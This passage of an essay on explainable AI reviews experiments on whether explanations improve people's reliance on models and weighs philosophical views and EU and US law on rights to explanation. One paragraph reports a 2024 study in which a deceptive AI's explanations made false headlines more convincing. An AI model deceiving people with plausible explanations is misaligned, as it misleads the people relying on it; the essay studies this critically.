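Buijsman cites several other experiments in which explanations made little or no difference to people's reliance on a model or to their performance. In one of them, published in 2021, Xinru Wang and Ming Yin tested four common kinds of explanation on two tasks: predicting whether a defendant would reoffend and predicting what kind of forest grew on a piece of land. Few participants knew much about forests, and many of the explanations had no benefit on that task. On the reoffending task, showing how far each fact had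 pushed the prediction up or down helped somewhat. Counterfactual explanations did not seem to help people trust the model when they should have. The results suggest that people need to know something about a subject before they can use an explanation.

In 2023 Myura Nagendran and colleagues asked 86 intensive-care doctors what they would prescribe for 16 patients with sepsis. An AI's recommendation strongly influenced the doses they chose, but adding a simple explanation did not increase its influence. Doctors who said they found the explanations useful were no more influenced by them than the other doctors were. The experiment measured only how much the advice influenced the doctors, so it cannot show whether patients would have been better off.

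Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments in a 2024 meta-analysis. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two would have done alone, and explanations made no significant difference. The experiments had all appeared by mid-2023, so most tested systems that gave a prediction, perhaps with a chart or highlighting, rather than chatbots that can argue for an answer.

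### Explanations that people can check

Explanations had their clearest success in an experiment with mazes. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, showed 340 people mazes with four possible exits. A simulated AI suggested one and was right 80% of the time. Half of the participants also saw the AI's route to that exit highlighted. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall.

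In small and medium-sized mazes, the highlighting made no clear difference. In the largest, a 50-by-50 grid, people who saw the highlighted route accepted fewer wrong suggestions and got more mazes right. Vasconcelos and colleagues think people weigh the effort of checking advice against the effort of doing the task themselves or accepting the answer. Small mazes are easy to solve without help, but in a large one, following a coloured line takes much less work than searching for the exit.

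Four more studies support this account. When the researchers wrote the route out in words, such as "left, up, right", people accepted about as many wrong suggestions as they did with no explanation. When the line changed colour after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong suggestion, although only 15 people saw that version. People also over-relied less when a correct answer earned them 50 cents rather than one cent, and they valued explanations more when these were easy to read or came with hard mazes. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that many earlier explanations failed because checking them took about as much effort as doing the task.

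The highlighted route lets people confirm that an exit is correct without showing them how the model works. It would be just as useful if the AI had picked the exit at random and drawn the route afterwards. Buijsman counts the experiment's results in favour of explainability, but they show the value of being able to check advice rather than the value of understanding the AI.

Some high-stakes decisions allow this kind of checking. If a model outlines a fracture on an X-ray, the doctor can look at the bone. A loan officer could check that the network had the right income and debts, but not that its prediction was right, because whether an applicant will repay depends on things that have not happened yet.

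Buijsman mentions two other positive results. In 2025 de Jong and colleagues designed explanations for a particular task to make the AI easier to check, and participants over-relied on it less and did better overall. In 2024 Spatola had people solve reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that gave some of them only answers and others answers with explanations. People who got only answers relied on the chatbot more, and kept relying on it after it started making more mistakes. This fits the same pattern, since a reader can check the argument for a puzzle's answer, whatever produced the argument.

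### Explanations from language models

Language models can write a fluent explanation for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises an experiment in which explanations alone made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. Over-reliance fell when the answers cited sources or when the explanation of a wrong answer was inconsistent.

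In a second experiment summarised there, 400 people answered logic questions from the American law-school admission test and estimated numbers from pictures. The researchers tried a permanent warning about relying on the model, highlighting of words the model was unsure of, and advice that only hinted at the answer. Each reduced over-reliance in at least some versions of the task, but in general none improved appropriate reliance. Some participants became more confident after relying on the model inappropriately.

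*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that written explanations increased appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants were no better at telling right advice from wrong with explanations than without them. They overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

People can rely on a model more appropriately without getting better at judging it, as long as the model is usually right. Suppose it is right 80% of the time, and explanations lead people to accept five more of every 100 recommendations, regardless of whether they are right. On average, people will accept four more right recommendations and one more wrong one, for a net gain of three good decisions. If the model were right only 40% of the time, they would accept two more right ones and three more wrong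 ones, for a net loss of one. A hospital that tested explanations with a good model could therefore wrongly expect them to keep helping if the model got worse.

Explanations are even more dangerous when the model is deceptive. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), participants rated how much they believed true and false news headlines that an AI had classified either honestly or deceptively. The deceptive AI was more convincing than the honest one when it gave explanations, and it could strengthen people's belief in misinformation.

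Showing people the evidence may be better than showing them explanations. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that participants who said they relied on the AI more used its explanations more often, while those who used the underlying evidence tended to rely on the AI less. This is only a correlation. Looking at evidence might make people more careful, or careful people might be more likely to look at it.

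Buijsman cites a 2023 study of 758 management consultants, some of whom used GPT-4. On a business problem for which the model lacked some of the relevant information, consultants who used GPT-4 gave answers 23% worse than those who worked alone. Those who also had a short training session on using it did even worse. Newer models are much more capable, so there is no reason to expect the same loss today. But people also have less reason to check a better model's work, and they may be less prepared for the mistakes it still makes.

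### Whether the null results count against understanding

Buijsman replies that the explanations in the disappointing experiments failed to make people understand the models, and there is some evidence for this. He points out that some of the researchers also tested participants' understanding of the model, for example by asking them to predict its output for a new case, and that participants who had seen explanations did no better. Someone who has grasped an explanation of a process should usually be better at predicting what it will do, so these participants seem not to have grasped one.

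This reply is reasonable because it relies on a separate test of understanding. If Buijsman had inferred that people failed to understand only because they decided badly, no experiment could have counted against him. But he still doesn't have enough evidence that understanding helps. The mazes and puzzles don't provide it, because people did better there by checking answers and may have learned nothing about the model.

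An experiment could refute his reading. Researchers would give two groups of loan officers the same advice from the same points sheet, and train one group until its members could reliably predict the sheet's score for new applicants. If the trained officers were still no better than the others at spotting the sheet's mistakes, understanding the sheet would not have helped them. If they did better, the reason might be that the training also taught them about lending. To check this, a third group could spend the same time learning about borrowers without seeing the sheet.

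In a similar experiment, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate the prices of New York flats with help from a model. Some people saw the model as a short formula, while others saw a black box that gave identical estimates. Those who saw the formula were better at predicting the model's estimates. But they did not follow those estimates more closely, and they were worse at noticing when the model was badly wrong, apparently because they had too much information to process.

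These experiments are the most direct evidence against Buijsman's reading, since by his own test the participants did understand the model better. They don't refute it completely, because the participants were members of the public who had only just seen the formula, and an officer who had used a points sheet for years might know from experience where it goes wrong. But anyone who claims that understanding a model helps people catch its errors now needs an experiment that shows it.

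Buijsman himself co-wrote a study with a similar result. *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) found that familiar analogies could help people understand what a stated accuracy meant, but that better understanding did not necessarily improve reliance or performance. This is only indirect evidence, because knowing how accurate a model is differs from knowing how it works.

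In all these experiments, people judge one case at a time. The pneumonia researchers instead used their understanding to find and repair a fault in a model before any doctor relied on it. They had time, medical knowledge and the power to change the model, all of which participants in a half-hour online study lack. The instrumental case for interpretable models is therefore better supported for developers and auditors than for people who must accept or reject a recommendation.

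### Choosing between accuracy and explanation

In 2022 Anne-Marie Nussberger and colleagues published seven studies, with 2,475 participants in total, that asked people how much they value interpretability in AI. People rated it positively in many uses of AI, and thought it more important when the stakes were high or the AI was distributing something scarce. But when they had to choose between interpretability and accuracy in those same situations, they prioritized accuracy.

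In a study published in 2021, Sabine van der Veer and colleagues organised two British citizens' juries, each with 18 members who met for five days to hear about AI and discuss it. The jurors then chose between more accurate systems and systems that were easier to explain. They favoured accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching donated kidneys to patients, but valued explanations at least as much as accuracy for screening job applicants and deciding how to deal with offenders.

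The jurors' choices can help a hospital judge what its patients would accept, and they broadly fit what philosophers on both sides have said. London argues mainly from medicine, where the jurors agreed with him, and Vredenburgh often argues from jobs and public administration. But the choices cannot show whether understanding is valuable in itself. Jurors who favoured explanations said explanations would help people learn and improve their prospects, and would help expose bias, which are instrumental benefits. A vote for accuracy doesn't show that understanding has only instrumental value either, since a parent who cancels a child's music lessons to pay for medicine may still think music is valuable in itself.

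People can also be wrong about how an explanation affects them. The intensive-care doctors' opinions of the explanations were unrelated to how much the explanations influenced them. Someone who votes for an explainable system because she expects to catch its mistakes might change her vote after reading about the New York flats study.

A survey could address the question more directly by asking people to compare Bank A and Bank B with every effect of understanding held fixed. It would show how many people share the intuition that Bank A is better, but a sceptic could attribute even a widely shared intuition to habit.

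## What to demand of AI in high-stakes decisions

The citizens' jurors wanted accuracy from a stroke test and explanations from an employer. The philosophical positions also imply different demands for different institutions. How much these demands conflict depends largely on how much accuracy an institution would lose by using a model people can follow.

### A lender, a hospital and a court

Someone who thinks reliability is enough would ask our bank to show that the network predicts repayment well for recent applicants, for different groups of borrowers, and in bad years as well as good ones. The bank would have trouble showing this, because it only learns whether the people it accepted repay. It could learn about the others by lending to some of them at random. Suppose it lends to 100 refused applicants for whom the network predicted an average repayment chance of 60%, and 80 of them repay.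 The network has been underestimating how likely refused applicants are to repay.

Someone who wants interpretability for its results would ask the bank to build a points sheet too, and to use it if it predicts about as well as the network, because staff and auditors could then find its faults. Vredenburgh would ask the bank to tell applicants its main rules and the reasons for them, and to let them contest mistakes. Someone who values understanding in itself would want the points sheet even if it were somewhat less accurate. A well-tested sheet could often satisfy all of them, since interpretable models of tabular data often lose little or no accuracy. But suppose the sheet misjudges 200 more applicants per 10,000. Someone who puts the model's accuracy first would keep the network, while someone who cares about final decisions would ask whether staff who can read the sheet would catch at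 least 200 of its mistakes.

The conflict is sharper in a hospital. London would let doctors use an opaque model to read scans once trials show that it helps patients. A doctor who remembers the asthma rule would want to inspect the model before the trial, but for images there may be no accurate model that she can understand. The patient mainly wants an accurate test result. She has a stronger claim to an explanation when a model recommends a treatment, because the recommendation may depend on how somebody weighed pain against survival. A hospital could reasonably use an opaque model to detect a disease but not to choose the treatment.

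A court that detains defendants before trial seriously harms people who cannot go elsewhere, so on Vredenburgh's account it must not use a procedure that gives them no chance to understand how to comply with its rules. Switching to a model that people can understand may sacrifice little accuracy, at least if other places resemble Broward County, where short rule lists predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS. But someone who demands reliability might reject both, since each is wrong about a third of the time. Reliability is sometimes the stricter demand, because a court could disclose the whole rule list and still detain many people who would not have been rearrested.

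People in all four camps can agree that an institution should test a model in the setting where it will be used, since explaining a bad model does not make its decisions good. They disagree about who has to understand the model. If understanding matters because it exposes faults, the bank could show its model to an auditor who promises to keep it secret. But that would not satisfy an applicant's own right to an explanation.

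### Explaining decisions instead of systems

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, argues that the demand for "explicable AI" should apply to particular decisions rather than to the systems that make them. He expects his daughter to explain herself when she hits her brother, but not when she suddenly starts dancing. It would be a mistake to require children to explain everything they do, because whether a child owes an explanation depends on what she did and whether it harmed anyone. Similarly, a bank has to explain why it refused a loan, whether an officer or a network made the decision, but nobody is wronged if a program cannot explain a chess move. Robbins concludes that institutions should not let opaque models make decisions that require explanations.

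Robbins thinks this leaves many uses for opaque models. A bank can use one to block a card when a payment looks fraudulent, because the customer can confirm she made it. An emergency service can use one to listen for signs of cardiac arrest. He cites one that was right 93% of the time, compared with 73% for human operators, and detected cardiac arrests 30 seconds faster on average. Doctors can use one to pick out moles that look cancerous, because they will do a biopsy before treating anyone.

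These uses are less harmless than he suggests. He says the emergency system cannot cause harm, since a caller whose cardiac arrest it misses would have been no better off without it. But operators might come to assume that there is no cardiac arrest unless the system reports one, a worry he mentions in a footnote. Biopsies correct the model only when it flags a harmless mole. Suppose 20 of 1,000 moles are malignant, and the model flags 100 moles, including 19 of the malignant ones. Biopsies will clear the 81 harmless moles it flagged, but the patient with the twentieth malignant mole goes home without a biopsy. An explanation might not have helped her, but a hospital has to count the risk to her when it decides whether a use is low-risk.

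Robbins also disagrees with Vredenburgh about who most needs explanations. He thinks the main purpose of an explanation is to give people meaningful control over a decision, so they can accept, disregard, challenge or overrule it. The loan officer needs an explanation to have that control. The applicant might be interested to learn that her debts were too high for her income, but she probably doesn't know what level would justify a refusal. Robbins accepts that the bank should sometimes tell her for other reasons, such as letting her contest a mistake.

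The "catch" in Robbins's title comes from Joseph Heller's novel *Catch-22*. An explanation for refusing a loan is useful for controlling the decision only if somebody can tell whether the considerations in it are acceptable. Income relative to rent is an acceptable consideration, for example, but height is not. But if the bank already knows which considerations are acceptable, Robbins argues, it can write them into an ordinary program and doesn't need machine learning.

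*Justifiability and AI* offers a good reply. A law school might agree that only college grades and admission-test scores should count, without knowing how much weight to give each, and machine learning could find the best weights. The pneumonia project suggests another. The researchers recognised the asthma rule as dangerous when they saw it, but they could not have listed every dangerous pattern in advance. The bank can use both ideas by having a computer learn the points sheet from past loans and then striking out any line its staff find unacceptable.

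In *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, Robbins (2025) first asks whether people can check a model's individual outputs without a post-hoc explanation. They can look at a photograph to see whether it contains a cat, so he thinks an explanation of that output has no ethical value. An explanation might still teach people something. If a model identifies cancerous moles by a feature that dermatologists have ignored, they can investigate whether that feature matters. But nobody can check whether a hiring model chose the best candidate, because someone it rejected might have done better. Robbins treats loan refusals similarly.

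Robbins accepts that when nobody can check a model's outputs, people need to know what the model took into account, but he doubts that post-hoc methods can show this. He compares these methods to a translation from a language nobody can read, which leaves no way to judge its accuracy. The network might also have learned a combination of features that stands in for race but that people have no words for. This is too pessimistic, since the bank's engineers can at least test whether a particular item, such as the postcode, affects the estimate. Still, his advice to avoid black boxes where a decision requires an explanation is sound.

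### Publishing goals and performance

Under a 2021 proposal by Michele Loi and colleagues, as Buijsman describes it, institutions would tell people what a system is for, how the developers turned that goal into technical specifications, and how well the system achieves it. A bank that keeps its network would publish what it trained the network to optimise, the network's error rates and biases, and how well the bank's appeals process works, but it would not have to explain how the network reaches its outputs.

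For example, the bank could announce that the network predicts whether a borrower will default within two years, that the bank refuses anyone with less than a 75% chance of repaying, and that its officers overturn 8% of refusals on appeal. A consumer group could then argue that the cut-off is too strict, or ask why so few appeals succeed. This would give a reliabilist much of the evidence she wants, and help the public judge whether the bank is using its power properly. But our applicant still would not know why the bank refused her. Buijsman likewise objects that people could use this information to challenge the system as a whole, but would struggle to challenge the reasoning behind a single decision.

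Judging a system by its outcomes, as Taylor recommends, has a similar limit. *Justifiability and AI*, which argues for a right to a justification, describes an algorithm that ranks 100 patients for kidney transplants. The first 50 places go to white patients in their fifties, all in poor health, and the rest go to black patients in their twenties, all in good health. Without knowing how the algorithm works, Tom, a black patient in 57th place, can see that this ranking would be very hard to justify. But if the ranking looked fair overall, he could not tell from it whether he got his place because his file contained someone else's blood test.

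### Keeping opaque models away from the final decision

Buijsman would let institutions use opaque models in high-stakes work if people can explain the final decision without referring to the model. He advises against models whose output is much the same as the decision, such as one that tells a doctor whether her patient has sepsis. Doctors may follow or reject such a model's advice without being able to judge it. Buijsman describes three arrangements that he thinks avoid this problem.

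An AI system can help doctors investigate possible sepsis without predicting whether the patient has it. It lists diagnoses to consider and suggests tests that would make the doctors less uncertain. The doctors order the tests, interpret the results and make the diagnosis, which they can explain to the patient in ordinary medical terms.

This gives someone with a right to an explanation most of what they could want. It would satisfy a reliabilist only if patients did better with the system than without it, because a diagnosis that doctors can explain may still be wrong. Some opacity also remains. Suppose the system suggests a blood test for one patient but not for another, who turns out to have sepsis. The second patient's doctors can explain that the tests they ran showed no sign of infection, but not why the system failed to suggest the test that would have revealed it. As Buijsman recognises,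 the arrangement relies on doctors staying skilled enough to know which tests a patient needs.

The second arrangement comes from breast-cancer screening in Sweden. Normally two radiologists examine each scan. In the new arrangement, one radiologist and an AI system examine it independently, and the woman has further tests if either flags a possible cancer. Buijsman reports that this saved a lot of work and found more cancers. An AI system can find more of the cancers the first radiologist missed than a second radiologist would if it makes different mistakes from the first radiologist. Suppose the first radiologist finds 48 of 60 cancers. A colleague with similar training might find four of the 12 she missed, while an AI system that was no more accurate overall might find seven.

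London could approve of this arrangement if the extra cancers found were worth the extra false alarms. People who worry about over-reliance should like it too, because the radiologist makes her judgement without seeing the AI's. But some women will have further tests only because the AI system flagged their scans, and perhaps nobody will be able to tell them why it did. Hearing that the radiologist saw nothing suspicious may not comfort them much. This seems acceptable because the tests will soon give each woman a diagnosis that doctors can explain. Someone who thinks that understanding matters in itself would still count her weeks of not knowing why as a loss, though perhaps a small one compared with finding more cancers.

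In the third arrangement, a health insurer's AI system scores each claim, and the insurer automatically pays those with high enough scores. It sends the rest to an employee, describing them as complicated cases that need human attention. She examines them without help from AI and approves a sizeable share. Buijsman argues that everyone whose claim fails can get an explanation from the person who rejected it, and that those whose claims succeed don't need one.

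But some people whose claims succeed may complain about the wait. If the system pays one patient the same day and sends another's equally good claim to an employee for a three-week review, the second patient might reasonably ask why. If most of the people who wait have rare illnesses, or come from one part of the city, the delay could be unfair even if the insurer eventually pays every valid claim. The insurer could find this pattern with statistics, but it might not be able to explain an individual delay.

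Our bank could copy the insurer. The network would approve anyone with an estimate of at least 75%, and an officer with a points sheet would decide the other applications without seeing the network's estimates. The officer could truthfully tell our applicant, whose estimate was 70%, that the bank refused her because of her debts. But this is only part of the explanation, because she would have got the loan with the same debts if the network had given her 76%. By Taylor's standard, the network's estimate made a difference to the refusal, so Buijsman is too quick to say that the AI need not feature in the explanation.

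He could reply that the applicant has what she needs. She can check whether the officer's reason is good, and she can see from the points sheet what would get her a loan whatever the network predicts. This seems to be enough for Vredenburgh's informed self-advocacy. The reply is less satisfying if she learns that a man with the same income and debts got a loan because the network approved him, since nobody can tell her what made his application better.

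The arrangement also works only where approving one person does not mean refusing another. An insurer can pay every valid claim, but if an opaque model chose who received a hospital's only kidney, it would also decide who did not, and a human review of those patients' cases would come too late. Jobs and university places raise the same problem. A court could use the arrangement more easily, by automatically releasing defendants whom a model rates as low-risk and giving everyone else a hearing before a judge who doesn't see the rating.

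### What the law requires

European law gives people some right to an explanation. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. A company can still make such decisions in some cases, such as when they are necessary for a contract, but the person can then ask for human intervention and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Taylor notes that lawyers have disagreed about whether the GDPR creates a right to explanation.

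The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) settled part of this dispute in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025). An Austrian mobile phone company had refused CK a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a consumer-law blog post. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by not telling her enough about the logic of the assessment, or at least by not properly explaining why it couldn't. The court responsible for enforcing that decision asked the CJEU what the firm had to tell her.

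According to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the judgment, the firm must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. It might do this partly by telling her how far different data would have changed the result. Merely giving her the algorithm is not enough. If the firm thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see. National law cannot impose a general rule denying access whenever a trade secret is involved.

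This is close to Vredenburgh's view, because the CJEU treats the explanation as a means for the customer to understand and challenge the decision. Its answer doesn't depend on understanding being valuable in itself. The explanation must also describe what was "actually applied", so a letter citing a customer's age when the model had used the age of her accounts would not be enough. The contract would have cost only 10 euros a month, so the GDPR may protect people even where Vredenburgh would think the stakes too low for a right to explanation.

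It is less clear what a firm should do if nobody can follow its model. The firm could find and test a change that would have reversed the decision, but this might not describe the principles it applied. Babic and Cohen, in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, argue against making explainability a legal requirement, partly because current methods often cannot guide people's actions. This is a good objection to requiring a post-hoc explanation of every black box, but a weaker one to requiring explanations of credit decisions, since lenders can usually choose a model that people can follow.

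A lender might try to avoid these duties by having an officer sign every refusal, so that no decision was solely automated. The CJEU made this harder in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score to decide whether to lend. The bank might therefore still have to explain its decisions if its officer approved whatever the network approved. It would have a stronger case that the officer made the decision herself if she never saw the network's estimate and used the points sheet instead.

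The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including many that assess creditworthiness or help judges apply the law. Article 13 requires developers to make these systems transparent enough that the organisations using them can interpret the outputs and use them properly. Article 14 requires oversight by people who can understand a system's limits, avoid relying on it too much, and override it. Both articles fit the view that understanding is needed for good results, but the experiments on explanations give little reason to think transparency alone will make oversight effective.

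Article 86 is closer to a right for decision subjects. For certain decisions that significantly affect a person, it entitles her to a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. This resembles Robbins's proposal, since the organisation must explain the decision but not every step of the model's calculation. If our bank adopted the insurer's arrangement, it would probably have to tell the applicant both why the officer refused her and that the network had declined to approve her automatically.

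The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties. They now apply from December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and from August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, which include much medical AI. Article 86 is in a separate part of the Act, on remedies, but it applies only to high-risk systems, so it may have little practical effect until the other duties apply.

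Other laws focus more on outcomes. Taylor mentions a New York City law on automated hiring that relies partly on audits of results, which suits people who think reliability and fair outcomes are enough. None of these laws explicitly requires an institution to accept more mistakes because understanding is valuable for its own sake.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles people to specific reasons when a lender refuses them credit, whether an officer or a model made the decision. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, the lender cannot just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score. According to the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered, but the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The 23-year-old with a 22-month-old account could therefore get a letter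 that gives "length of credit history" as the reason. This would be true, and better than giving his age as the reason, but he still wouldn't know that he could get the loan by waiting two months.
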